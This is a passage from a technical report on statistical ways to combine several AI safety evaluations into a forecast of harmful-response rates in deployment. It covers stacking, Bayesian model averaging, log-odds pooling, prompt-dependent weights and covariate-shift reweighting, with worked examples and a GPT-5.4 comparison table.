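Analysts should also check what their software optimises. Karim notes that, by default, a widely used R package finds non-negative weights by least squares and then rescales them to sum to one. The rescaled weights may not have the best cross-validated score, so the guarantee does not directly cover them. The package also uses squared error for yes-or-no outcomes.

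Zulj and colleagues work with a different guarantee, the oracle property:

$$\frac{L(\hat w)}{\min_w L(w)} \to 1 \quad \text{in probability, as } n \to \infty$$

Here $L(w)$ is the total squared difference between the combined predictions and the true expected values. Zulj and colleagues proved this property for stacking Bayesian linear regressions with normal priors. For logistic regression, the model most relevant to yes-or-no harms, they rely on an earlier theorem about candidates fitted without priors. Extending that theorem to Bayesian candidates requires each candidate's coefficients to converge to fixed values at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. They say nobody has yet proved this convergence for misspecified Bayesian models with data of this kind, although related results suggest it is plausible.

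The logistic theorem also covers only squared error, and it requires the best combination's total squared error to grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$. Most misspecified candidates eventually satisfy this, but for rare harms it can take a very large number of responses. If the best combination is typically wrong by 100 per 100,000, its squared error is one in a million per response, and the total exceeds $\sqrt{n}$ only after a trillion responses. The condition is sufficient for the proof but not necessary for stacking to work, so stacking may do well with far fewer responses, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

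Zulj and colleagues simulated outcomes from 1,000 variables and gave their linear candidate models only 14 of them. With 50 or 100 observations, stacking did as well as or better than picking the candidate with the lowest cross-validation error. The gains were largest when the sample was small and the data noisy. This is some evidence for stacking as a general method, but the outcomes were continuous, and the simulations included nothing like an event that happens once in 10,000 turns.

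### What "optimal" is relative to

All of these guarantees compare the fitted combination with the best one in the permitted class, which may still be bad. If none of the candidates detects that a certain kind of request is dangerous, their best average won't either. A combination outside the permitted class may also score better. In the example with short and long conversations, more data would make the estimates of the constant weights more precise but would not close the gap between −304 and −259.

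Which weights are best also depends on the scoring rule and on the distribution the labels came from, so weights fitted on a benchmark still need the correction for distribution shift.

Finally, the guarantees assume a sample that grows without limit, and when harms are rare, the precision of the weights depends much more on the number of harmful responses than on $n$. In the example, with 48 harmful responses, the estimated weight on B is 0.20, give or take 0.04. There are about 200 times as many harmless responses, but they add very little precision. With only five harmful responses in the same 10,000, the overall rate would be 0.05%, lower than either candidate's forecast, and B would get no weight.

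### Stacking and Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging is a widely recommended alternative that weights each model by the probability that it is the true one:

$$P(M_k \mid \text{data}) \propto P(M_k)\,P(\text{data} \mid M_k)$$

If one of the candidates is the true model and the prior probabilities are right, this is the optimal way to combine them. Otherwise, as Yao explains, the weight almost always ends up on the single model closest to the truth, even if others are nearly as close and contain information that it lacks.

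An example shows how differently the two methods behave. Outcomes are uniformly distributed between −3 and 1. Model 1 spreads 99% of its probability evenly from −4 to 0 and the other 1% evenly from 0 to 2. Model 2 spreads 1% over the first interval and 99% over the second. Model 1 is therefore better for outcomes below 0, which are 75% of the total.

With unlimited data, stacking gives Model 1 a weight of 0.755. The combined forecast then assigns outcomes above 0 a probability of 0.01 × 0.755 + 0.99 × 0.245, or 25%, which is their true frequency. Under Bayesian model averaging with equal priors, each observation multiplies the odds in favour of Model 1 by about 10 on average, so after ten observations the odds are typically around 10 billion to one. The combined forecast then assigns outcomes above 0 a probability of only 1%.

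The stacking weight of 0.755 is close to 0.75, the probability that Model 1 is the better model for a random outcome. Yao reports that stacking weights approximately match these probabilities when nearly every outcome has one model that is clearly better than the rest. The margin has to be large. If each model put 80% on its main interval instead of 99%, Model 1 would still be better 75% of the time, but its stacking weight would be 0.92.

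When harms are rare, one evaluation usually beats another by a tiny margin, so a developer should not read a weight as the share of prompts on which an evaluation does best. In the conversation example, candidate A forecasts better than B in all 9,952 harmless cases, which are 99.5% of the total, but its weight is 0.8. A gives a harmless response a probability of 99.9%, hardly better than B's 98%, while B gives a harmful response a probability of 2%, which is 20 times A's 0.1%.

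Bayesian model averaging would do badly on the same data. The difference of 47 between the two log scores corresponds to odds of more than $10^{20}$ to one in favour of A, so the combined forecast would be 0.1% for every prompt, about a fifth of the benchmark's actual harm rate.

Bayesian model averaging has two further drawbacks for this purpose. Its weights can depend heavily on priors that barely affect the forecasts. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 100 barely changes the fitted model but divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10. Bayesian model averaging also handles duplicates poorly, because three copies of a weak candidate together start with three times the prior probability of one copy. Copies don't affect stacking, which is useful because safety benchmarks overlap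 so much.

Stacking seems the better choice for combining evaluations, because a developer has no reason to think any one of them is the true model of harm.

### A weighted average cannot leave the range of its candidates

With weights that are non-negative and sum to one, the combined forecast always lies between the lowest and the highest candidate. If every candidate is too low, so is the combination, and more data cannot fix this.

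We can check how often this matters using OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues compared three forecasts for nine categories of disallowed content: the rate in a simulated deployment, the production rate of GPT-5.2 (the previous model), and the line fitted to earlier models' test scores. The table gives rates per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Simulation | Previous rate | Fitted line | Realised rate | Position |
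|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 54 | 110.2 | above |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 48 | 63.4 | above |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.8 | 19 | 39.0 | above |
| Violence | 11.5 | 11.4 | 12 | 13.7 | above |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 12.3 | above |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.8 | under 1 | 4.6 | above |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 | below |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 24.9 | 24 | 15.9 | at the edge |
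| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 13.2 | under 4 | 11.4 | inside |

The line forecasts and the last column are this report's calculations from OpenAI's rounded figures. OpenAI does not report either. For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, where some tests found no unsafe answers, the line forecasts assume at least 50 prompts per test. For extremism, they also assume the same number of prompts for every model.

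The realised rate was outside the range of the forecasts in seven of the nine categories. For violent wrongdoing, the published figures are too rounded to tell whether the rate was above or below the lowest forecast. The rate for non-violent wrongdoing was inside the range only because the line forecast was far too low.

Chance could explain two of the seven misses, those for self-harm and violence. OpenAI's production sample had about 700,000 items, which implies a standard error of about 0.7 per 100,000 for self-harm and 1.4 for violence. Both realised rates were within two standard errors of the nearest forecast. The other five rates were further away, and all were above the range of forecasts. For hate, the best possible weights would have used the simulation alone, which was 36% too low.

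Nine categories from a single release are not much evidence, and the same change in users or in the product may have affected several of them. But the result suggests that the range limit is a problem in practice as well as in theory.

Prompt-dependent weights would not have helped here, because each of the three forecasts is a single rate for all traffic. When forecasts vary by prompt, such weights can move the combined forecast's average over traffic outside the range of the individual forecasts' averages. For any one prompt, the combined forecast still stays within the range of the individual forecasts for that prompt.

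### Getting outside the range

Le and Clarke drop all constraints on the weights. In their example, two predictors carry separate information. If the weights must sum to one, each predictor gets a weight of ½ and the combined prediction is half the size it should be. Giving each a weight of 1 corrects this. But for probabilities, unrestricted weights can produce forecasts below 0 or above 1, so it is safer to adjust the forecast on another scale.

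**An intercept.** The smallest change is the shift already used for a single candidate, a constant added to the log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit} p^*(x) = a + \operatorname{logit} p(x), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For rare harms, this multiplies every forecast by about $e^a$. The constant has to be fitted on real or realistic traffic, because one fitted on benchmark labels would reproduce the benchmark's harm rate.

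Earlier releases are one possible source. In Williams and colleagues' published figures, the simulation's forecasts for the nine categories were too low by an average factor of 1.33 for GPT-5.1 and 1.42 for GPT-5.2. (These are geometric means, calculated here, and OpenAI made both sets of forecasts retrospectively.) Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecasts by the combined factor of 1.38 raises the one for hate from 25.1 to 34.5, which is closer to the realised 39.0 than any of the three original forecasts. Six of the nine forecasts improve and three get worse. The typical error falls only from a factor of 1.48 to 1.41, because an intercept can correct only the bias that the categories share.

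A forecast is calibrated if, for example, harm follows 1% of the time when the forecast is 1%. Calibrating each candidate separately does not ensure that their weighted average is calibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a proof that a weighted average of two different calibrated density forecasts is never calibrated. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes recalibration before and after combining, and several nonlinear alternatives.

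One of these is the beta-transformed linear pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting introduced in 2010. It passes the weighted average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution:

$$p^*(x) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_k w_k f_k(x)\Big)$$

*Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) notes that setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives the ordinary weighted average. Changing only $\beta$ multiplies small forecasts by about $\beta$, much as an intercept would. Changing $\alpha$ also spreads the forecasts out or pulls them together. With $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 1$, a forecast of 2% falls by a third, to 1.4%, but a forecast of 1 per 100,000 falls by two thirds. For rare harms, a small error in $\alpha$ could therefore add more error than the recalibration removes.

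**Pooling on the log-odds scale.** The developer can also combine the candidates' log-odds instead of their probabilities:

$$\operatorname{logit} p(x) = a + \sum_k b_k \operatorname{logit} f_k(x)$$

This is a logistic regression with the candidates as its inputs. It is most useful when the candidates use different information. Suppose 10% of prompts are on a risky topic and, independently, 10% are in long conversations, and each multiplies the chance of harm by five. Candidate A uses only the topic, candidate B uses only conversation length, and both are calibrated. The table shows harmful responses per 100,000.

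| Prompt | True rate | A | B | Equal-weight average | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe topic, short | 10 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Risky topic, short | 50 | 70 | 14 | 42 | 50 |
| Safe topic, long | 50 | 14 | 70 | 42 | 50 |
| Risky topic, long | 250 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 250 |

For a long conversation on a risky topic, both candidates forecast 70, so every weighted average is also 70, although the true rate is 250. The log-odds pool recovers the true rates almost exactly with $b_A = b_B = 1$ and an intercept that divides out the overall rate of 19.6. These coefficients sum to two. If they had to be non-negative and sum to one, with no intercept, the pool would always lie between the two forecasts, as a weighted average does.

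The extra freedom makes the fit less stable. When two candidates are nearly identical, the regression can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one. The oracle results for stacking concern weighted averages of predictions, so they do not automatically apply to a log-odds pool. Yao lists geometric combinations of forecasts, which are closely related to log-odds pools, among the open questions. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) reports that most applications still use the linear pool. With only a few dozen harmful responses from realistic traffic, a developer can probably estimate a single intercept shared across categories, but not a separate coefficient for every candidate.

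## Letting the weights vary with the prompt

Constant weights give a candidate the same influence on prompts it forecasts well and prompts it forecasts badly, which is why they fell short in the example with short and long conversations. Prompt-dependent weights can correct this, but the analyst must estimate many more numbers, often from only a few dozen harmful responses.

### An example with two kinds of prompt

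Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.2% of plain prompts and 20% of adversarial prompts, which users write to provoke harm. Candidate A forecasts 0.2% and 5%, respectively, so it is right only about plain prompts. Candidate B forecasts 4% and 20%, so it is right only about adversarial prompts. Half of the benchmark prompts are adversarial, compared with 1% of traffic. The deployed harm rate is therefore 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 20%, or 0.40%.

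With a constant weight $w$ on B, the combined forecast is $0.002 + 0.038w$ for plain prompts and $0.05 + 0.15w$ for adversarial ones. The expected log score per benchmark prompt is

$$\begin{aligned}S(w) = {} & \tfrac12\big[0.002\log(0.002+0.038w)+0.998\log(0.998-0.038w)\big]\\ & +\tfrac12\big[0.2\log(0.05+0.15w)+0.8\log(0.95-0.15w)\big]\end{aligned}$$

This is highest at $w = 0.774$. On the benchmark, the average forecast is 9.9%, close to the actual harm rate of 10.1%. In traffic, however, the same weights give a forecast of 3.3%, about eight times the true rate, because nearly all prompts there are plain and B greatly overstates their risk.

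The analyst can apply the correction in step 3, refitting the constant weight so that each kind of prompt counts in proportion to its share of traffic. This replaces the two factors of ½ with 0.99 and 0.01, and the best weight on B falls to 0.007. The forecast for traffic is then 0.28%, which is 30% too low. Adversarial prompts account for half of the harm in traffic but only 1% of the prompts in the score, so the fit gives almost no weight to B, the candidate that is right about them.

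| Weights | Weight on B, plain | Weight on B, adversarial | Forecast, plain | Forecast, adversarial | Forecast for traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, fitted on the benchmark | 0.774 | 0.774 | 3.1% | 16.6% | 3.3% |
| Constant, refitted for traffic | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.23% | 5.1% | 0.28% |
| Set for each kind of prompt | 0 | 1 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.40% |

A constant weight of 0.038 would also give 0.40% for traffic, but only because two errors cancel. The forecast is too high for plain prompts, at 0.35%, and too low for adversarial ones, at 5.6%. The log score depends on the forecast for each prompt, not the average, so fitting by log score does not produce this weight.

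The example is favorable to prompt-dependent weights because it has only two kinds of prompt and plenty of labels. In that setting, the analyst could get the same 0.40% without the candidates, by counting harmful responses within each kind and averaging over traffic. Candidates are useful when some groups are too small for counting, or when the forecasts distinguish between prompts within a group.

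The example also assumes that the analyst can identify adversarial prompts perfectly, and mistakes in identifying them can make the forecast inaccurate. Suppose instead that a classifier flags every adversarial prompt but also 2% of plain ones, and that the candidates and the weights both rely on its flags. In the benchmark, 19.6% of flagged prompts lead to harm, so the fitted forecast for them is 19.6%. In traffic, only 6.8% of flagged prompts lead to harm, because two thirds of them are plain. The overall forecast for traffic therefore rises to 0.78%, about twice the true rate.

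### Three ways to build the weights

Real prompts have many features, and some, such as length, are continuous. An analyst therefore needs a formula for the weights instead of a separate number for every kind of prompt.

The simplest formula makes each weight a linear function of the features. Sill, Takacs and colleagues (2009), in *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking*, describe how they used it in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how many stars customers would give to films. If $z_1(x), \dots, z_M(x)$ are the features and $z_0(x) = 1$, then

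$$w_k(x)=\sum_{m=0}^{M} v_{km}\,z_m(x),\qquad p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=0}^{M} v_{km}\,z_m(x)\,f_k(x)$$

The forecast is linear in the unknown coefficients $v_{km}$, so the analyst can find them with one linear regression of the outcomes on the products $z_m(x) f_k(x)$. With two candidates and one feature that marks long conversations, the four inputs are the two forecasts and each forecast multiplied by the marker. Adding the marker by itself as a fifth input would shift every forecast for long conversations by the same amount, without moving weight from one candidate to the other. To limit overfitting, Sill and colleagues used ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero by adding $\lambda \sum v_{km}^2$ to the squared error.

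This formula works better for film ratings than for probabilities, because it doesn't keep the weights between 0 and 1. Suppose the weight on candidate B is 0.1 plus 0.02 for every turn, and the weight on A is the remainder. After 60 turns, B has a weight of 1.3 and A has −0.3. If A forecasts 50 harmful responses per 100,000 and B forecasts 5, the combined forecast is −8.5 per 100,000, which is not a probability and has no log score.

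Bayesian hierarchical stacking avoids this problem. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, keep the linear function but pass it through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_k(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha_k(x)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{\alpha_l(x)}},\qquad \alpha_k(x)=\mu_k+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta_{km}\,z_m(x)$$

Only differences between the $\alpha_k$ matter, so we fix the last one at zero. With two candidates, $\alpha_1(x)$ is the log-odds of the first one's weight. In the self-harm example at the start, the simulated-user test had a weight of 0.2 for a short question and 0.75 for the fortieth message. Setting $\mu = -1.4$ and adding 2.5 for a long conversation produces those weights.

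The coefficients have normal priors, whose spread is itself unknown:

$$\beta_{km}\sim N(0,\sigma_k^2),\qquad \mu_k\sim N(\mu_0,\tau_\mu^2),\qquad \sigma_k\sim N^{+}(0,\tau_\sigma^2)$$

Here $N^{+}$ is the positive half of a normal distribution. The parameter $\sigma_k$ controls how much the weight on candidate $k$ can vary between prompts. If every $\sigma_k$ is zero, the weights are constant, and if every $\sigma_k$ is very large, the priors do nothing to restrain them. Let $\pi_{ik}$ be the probability that candidate $k$, fitted without response $i$, gave to what happened. The log posterior density is then, up to a constant,

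$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(x_i)\,\pi_{ik}\Big)+\log(\text{prior density})$$

The sum over responses is the same total log score that constant-weight stacking maximises. But maximising the whole expression would always produce constant weights, because the normal prior density grows without limit as $\sigma_k$ and the coefficients $\beta_{km}$ all shrink towards zero together, and no finite amount of data can outweigh it. Yao and colleagues therefore draw many samples from the posterior distribution and average the weights over them. The average weights give the same forecast as averaging the forecasts from each sample, because the combined forecast is linear in the weights.

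Covariate-dependent stacking allows weights to rise and fall several times as a feature changes. Wakayama and Sugasawa (2024), in *Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent Stacking*, build each weight from basis functions, which can be smooth bumps spread over the space of features:

$$w_k(x)=\mu_k+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\gamma_{km}\,\phi_m(x),\qquad \phi_m(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-c_m\rVert^2}{2h^2}\Big)$$

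The centres $c_m$ come from clustering the data, and $h$ sets the width of the bumps. A positive $\gamma_{km}$ gives candidate $k$ more weight on prompts near $c_m$. The fit minimises squared error on held-out predictions plus a ridge penalty, $\sum_k \lambda_k \sum_m \gamma_{km}^2$. The penalty does not apply to $\mu_k$, so it pulls the weights towards constants rather than zero.

To choose the penalties, Wakayama and Sugasawa use an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It treats the $\gamma_{km}$ as random draws with variance $\tau_k^2$ and the outcomes as having noise variance $s^2$, then alternates between two steps:

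1. Given the current $\mu_k$, $\tau_k^2$ and $s^2$, compute the expected value and the uncertainty of every $\gamma_{km}$.
2. Given those, update $\mu_k$ by regression, set $s^2$ to the remaining mean squared error, and set $\tau_k^2$ to the average expected value of $\gamma_{km}^2$.

Once the estimates converge, the penalty is $\lambda_k = s^2/\tau_k^2$. A candidate whose usefulness varies a lot gets a large $\tau_k^2$ and therefore a small penalty. The algorithm is fast enough for hundreds of thousands of observations, but the weights are again unrestricted. For harm forecasts, it would be safer to use the bumps as features in a softmax.

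### Why unpooled weights collapse

With a discrete feature such as language, the analyst could fit separate constant weights within each group. This works well in large groups and badly in small ones. Suppose that for prompts in one language, A forecasts 0.5%, B forecasts 2%, and the true rate is 1%, so the right weight on B is one third. If the benchmark has 100 prompts in that language, there is a 37% chance that none leads to harm, which makes the best-scoring weight on B 0, and a 26% chance that two or more do, which makes it 1. The fitted weight is therefore at one extreme or the other 63% of the time.

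Continuous features make the problem worse because hardly any two prompts share the same values. Yao and colleagues point out that if the weight function is flexible enough, the best fit always puts all the weight on whichever candidate gave the highest probability to each observed outcome. With harm labels, that is the candidate with the lowest forecast for every harmless response and the one with the highest forecast for every harmful response, so the weights only reproduce the labels.

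Partial pooling prevents the collapse by pulling the weights of sparsely sampled groups towards the overall average. Suppose the average weight on B, estimated from the other languages, is one third, and the log-odds of the weight typically differ between languages by about 0.5. With 100 prompts, the posterior mean weight on B is 0.32 after no harmful responses and 0.36 after two, instead of 0 and 1.

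In larger groups, the data have more influence. If a group's own fit gives log-odds $\hat\alpha_j$ with standard error $e_j$, the pooled estimate is approximately

$$\alpha_j \approx \frac{\hat\alpha_j/e_j^2+\mu/\sigma^2}{1/e_j^2+1/\sigma^2}$$

When $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\hat\alpha_j = 3$, the weight estimated from the group's own data is 0.95 and the average is 0.5. Pooling lowers the group's weight to 0.65 if $e_j = 2$ but leaves it at 0.95 if $e_j = 0.2$. When harm is rare, $e_j$ depends mainly on the number of harmful responses, so a language with 10,000 labelled prompts but only two harmful responses still counts as a small group. A language missing from the benchmark gets roughly the average weights.

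Pooling towards the average makes sense only if the developer has no information about which groups are similar. If it does, Yao and colleagues suggest correlating the priors for similar groups. A developer could do this with related languages, for example, so that a few harmful responses in Czech would also affect the weights for Slovak.

### What the theory promises

A candidate with a poor average score can still be the best one for many inputs. Yao and colleagues give the example of an event whose probability is $x$, where $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A candidate that always forecasts 50% has an average log score of −0.69, and a candidate that forecasts $\sqrt{x}$ scores −0.58. But the constant forecast is better whenever $x$ is between about 0.25 and 0.67. Using it in that range and $\sqrt{x}$ elsewhere would raise the average score to about −0.56.

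Their Theorem 4 gives a lower bound on how much such switching can gain over constant weights. Divide the inputs into regions according to which candidate has the best expected log score, and let $\rho$ be the share of inputs in the largest region. Then

$$\text{gain per outcome} \;\ge\; -\log\rho + O(e^{-L}+\epsilon)$$

The numbers $L$ and $\epsilon$ describe how clearly the candidates differ. Except in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, the region's best candidate must give the actual outcome at least $e^L$ times the probability that any other candidate gives it. If two candidates are each best on half of the inputs by a wide margin, the gain is at least about $\log 2$, or 0.69. Constant weights would give the right candidate only half the weight, so the outcome would get about half the probability it could have had. If one candidate is best on 90% of the inputs, the bound falls to 0.11.

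The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the regions exactly, but in practice the analyst has to estimate them. For rare harms, the required margin is an even bigger obstacle, because candidates barely differ on harmless responses. In the example with two kinds of prompt, A assigns a probability of 99.8% to a harmless response to a plain prompt, and B assigns 96%, a ratio of only 1.04. B is the better candidate on adversarial prompts, but A assigns a higher probability to harmless responses, which make up 80% of the responses to those prompts. For any $L$ between 0.04 and 1.38, the condition fails on 90% of the benchmark, which makes the error term too large for the bound to be informative.

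The actual gain in that example is only 0.014 per prompt, about a fiftieth of $\log 2$, but it corresponds to the difference between a forecast of 3.3% for traffic and the correct 0.40%. Prompt-dependent weights can therefore be worth using even when they improve the average log score only slightly.

Wakayama and Sugasawa prove a different kind of result, an oracle inequality, which allows for the fact that the weights come from data. Let $R(g)$ be the expected squared distance between a combination $g$ and the true expected values. Up to a constant factor, and for large samples,

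$$E[R(\hat g)] \;\lesssim\; E\Big[R(g^*)+\frac{Q(g^*)}{n}\Big]+C\,\frac{\log\!\big(1+n_1^{(d+1)/2}\big)}{n_1}$$

where $\hat g$ is the fitted combination, $g^*$ is the best one available after allowing for the penalty $Q$, $d$ is the number of features, and $n_1$ is the number of held-out observations. Adding basis functions can lower $R(g^*)$, because the best combination can then follow the truth more closely. But $C$ is a worst case over every combination that the method allows, and Wakayama and Sugasawa note that it tends to grow as basis functions are added. The cost becomes negligible as the sample grows.

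The last part of the bound shrinks slowly as the sample grows, only about as fast as $\log n_1/\sqrt{n_1}$, because $C$ contains a term proportional to $\sqrt{n_1}$. With one feature, 100,000 held-out responses and all other constants equal to one, this part is about 0.036, roughly 300 times the remainder in the squared-error guarantee for constant weights. Even that smaller remainder was too large for the guarantee to rule out a forecast of zero for hate content.

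### What experiments have found

Evidence that varying weights help comes mainly from experiments in other fields. Yao and colleagues ran the one most like harm forecasting, because its outcomes are also yes or no. They used a survey of 3,020 households in an area of Bangladesh where arsenic contaminates the drinking water. Interviewers asked households with unsafe wells whether they would be interested in switching to a neighbour's well. Five logistic regressions predicted the answers from the arsenic level, the distance to the nearest safe well, education, and membership of community organisations. The stacking weights could depend on the same information.

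The researchers randomly split the data 50 times into 2,000 households for fitting and 1,020 for testing. On average, hierarchical stacking had a better log score than constant weights, unpooled weights or the best single regression. It also had the smallest calibration error and did best when each method was judged on the households it predicted worst. Unpooled weights had the largest calibration error, a sign of overconfidence. Only 7% of respondents had a high-school education or more, and the unpooled weights for this group were nearly all close to 0 or 1. With partial pooling, the weights barely depended on education. When the researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 100 to 1,200 households, unpooled weights did especially badly with the smallest sets.

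*BayesBlend* (Haines and Goold, 2024) includes a simulation that gives a sense of the possible gain under favourable conditions. Haines and Goold generated 100 yes-or-no outcomes, with the probability of "yes" rising steadily from 1% to 100%, and combined a candidate that assumed a low probability with one that assumed a high probability. On 33 validation outcomes, the total log score was −23.07 with constant weights and −20.38 with weights that changed with time, a gain of about 0.08 per outcome. Each candidate was better over roughly half of the range, so the theorem's bound would have been close to 0.69 if the two had been clearly separated. This was a single simulated dataset, and "yes" outcomes were far more common in it than harm is in deployment.

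Election polls provide a better test of partial pooling, because some American states have many polls and others very few. Yao and colleagues combined eight models to forecast the polls of the 2016 presidential election one week ahead, over 40 weeks and 50 states. They let the weights vary by state and fitted them to the previous four weeks of polls. Hierarchical stacking had the best log score overall, followed by constant weights, unpooled weights and picking one model. It only matched constant weights in states with few polls, so its advantage over them came from states with more polls. Giving similar states correlated priors helped slightly where polls were scarce. Hierarchical stacking's advantage was largest early in the year and shrank as more polls arrived, because the eight models' forecasts became more similar.

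The result for states with few polls suggests that partial pooling should prevent absurd weights for rare kinds of prompt in harm forecasts. But without data on a kind of prompt, it cannot show which candidate is best for that kind. Hierarchical stacking may therefore do no better than constant weights for kinds of prompt with few labelled harmful responses, which are probably the ones developers care about most.

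Gains have been modest even with large datasets. Wakayama and Sugasawa predicted land prices around Tokyo by combining three models, which grouped plots by nearest station, by ward and by prefecture. They fitted the models and weights to 186,149 prices from August 2018 to September 2022, and tested them on 8,768 prices from the following three months. The weights used 100 basis functions of location and time.

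| Method | Mean absolute error, as a share of the price |
|---|---|
| Weights varying with place and time | 16.5% |
| Constant weights | 17.2% |
| Equal weights | 18.3% |
| Best single model (by station) | 19.6% |

Varying weights beat the best single model by 3.1 percentage points, of which constant weights alone achieve 2.4. The test prices came from a later period than the training prices, so the weights transferred over a short interval, though within the same region and market.

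In the Netflix competition, Sill and colleagues combined 119 models with weights that depended on 24 features. Letting the weights vary lowered the typical error on the test set from 0.8634 to 0.8614 stars, or about 0.2%. They could estimate the 2,975 coefficients this required because they had about 1.4 million ratings representative of the test set. The first five features they added produced two thirds of the improvement. A developer has no comparable set of labelled responses from the new model's traffic before release.

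### Where varying weights gained nothing

Wakayama and Sugasawa compared varying weights with constant ones in six simulated settings, each with 100 datasets of 300 observations for fitting and 100 for testing. Varying weights were clearly better in three settings and did about as well as constant ones in the other three. In two of those three, one model was the best almost everywhere, so there was no reason to vary the weights. In the third, the rule that generated the data changed abruptly at a boundary, but constant weights still did as well. The varying-weight method kept the weights nearly constant in all three of these settings, so allowing them to vary made the results little worse.

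Varying the weights with the prompt helps only when the candidates' relative accuracy changes from one kind of prompt to another. A difference in risk is not enough to justify different weights. Coding questions and conversations about self-harm carry very different risks, but if one candidate forecasts both better than the others do, it should get most of the weight on both.

A recent application to astronomy had similarly mixed results. In *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking*, Lamirel, Moya and colleagues (2026) combined three models to estimate the masses and radii of stars, and tested the combination on a fifth of their 488 stars. For mass, hierarchical stacking improved the log score by 0.034 per star over the best single model, with a standard error of 0.024. For radius, the difference was smaller than its standard error. They attribute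 this to the simpler relationship between radius and the measured inputs, which made the three models' predictions similar. They compared stacking only with single models, so the gain for mass may come from averaging and not from letting the weights vary.

### How much flexibility to allow

The number of coefficients grows quickly. With four candidates and ten features, hierarchical stacking has 33, not counting the spreads of the priors, while the example with short and long conversations had only 48 harmful responses. Yao and colleagues do not expect the weights to depend on many features, even with partial pooling, and found that adding separate effects without interactions was often adequate. For a continuous feature, such as the number of turns, they recommend separate slopes above and below the median. They rescale every feature to a variance of 1, set $\tau_\mu$ and $\tau_\sigma$ to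 1 by default, and reduce $\tau_\sigma$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ when there are many features.

They also suggest plotting the difference between two candidates' log scores against each feature to see which features matter. When harms are rare, nearly all the points on such a plot would represent harmless responses, where the differences are tiny and always favour the lower forecast. Averaging the differences within broad groups would be more informative, provided each group contains several harmful responses.

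An analyst who expects sharp boundaries could use the method in *Conditional Super Learner* (Valdes, Interian and colleagues, 2021), which trains a classifier to pick one candidate for each region of inputs, refits each candidate on its own region, and repeats. Refitting would be risky for harm forecasts, since a region of mostly plain prompts might contain almost no harmful responses. Picking a single candidate also gives up averaging within a region. When the true rate lies between two forecasts, as in the example with 100 prompts, only a mixture can match it.

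Valdes and colleagues warn that a very flexible way of combining candidates can do worse than a simple one, because the extra estimation error may exceed the reduction in bias. They advise fitting several versions of increasing complexity and choosing among them by cross-validation. They prove that, under regularity conditions, this choice eventually does as well as the best version on the list. A developer could compare constant weights, weights that depend on prompt severity alone, and weights that depend on severity, language and number of turns. As with the candidates' own forecasts, the comparison needs held-out responses, so the developer has to repeat the whole fitting procedure, including the choice of $\sigma_k$ or $\lambda_k$, for each fold.

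## Correcting for the difference between benchmark prompts and real traffic

The weights in the last two sections come from labelled benchmark responses, so they suit the benchmark's mix of prompts. If traffic differs from the benchmark only in that mix, an analyst can correct for the difference using unlabelled prompts from traffic. The correction is exact in theory, but it needs benchmark prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, and safety benchmarks contain few.

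### Reweighting the benchmark

Let $b(x)$ be the share of prompt $x$ in the benchmark and $q(x)$ its share in traffic. The density ratio $r(x) = q(x)/b(x)$ is how much more common the prompt is in traffic. Under covariate shift, the chance $P(y \mid x)$ of each outcome given the prompt is the same in both places. For any quantity $g(x,y)$, such as a log score, it follows that

$$E_q[g]=\sum_{x,y} q(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,g(x,y)=\sum_{x,y} b(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{b(x)}\,P(y\mid x)\,g(x,y)=E_b[\,r\,g\,]$$

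An average over traffic therefore equals a weighted average over the benchmark. The middle step divides by $b(x)$, so every kind of prompt in traffic must also occur in the benchmark, a condition statisticians call overlap.

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace the use of this identity for fitting models to a paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. If $g$ is the log score of the combined forecast, the identity gives the reweighted objective for constant stacking weights:

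$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i)\,\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\pi_{ik}\Big)$$

As before, $\pi_{ik}$ is the probability that candidate $k$, fitted without response $i$, assigned to the observed outcome. In the example with plain and adversarial prompts, this reweighting lowered the weight on candidate B from 0.774 to 0.007.

The held-out scores here are based on importance-weighted cross-validation, which Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues introduced in 2007. A held-out response is independent of the data used to fit the candidate, so the identity applies to it with the fit held fixed. The expected weighted loss therefore exactly equals the loss on real traffic of a candidate fitted to $n-1$ responses, whether or not the analyst also reweighted the data when fitting.

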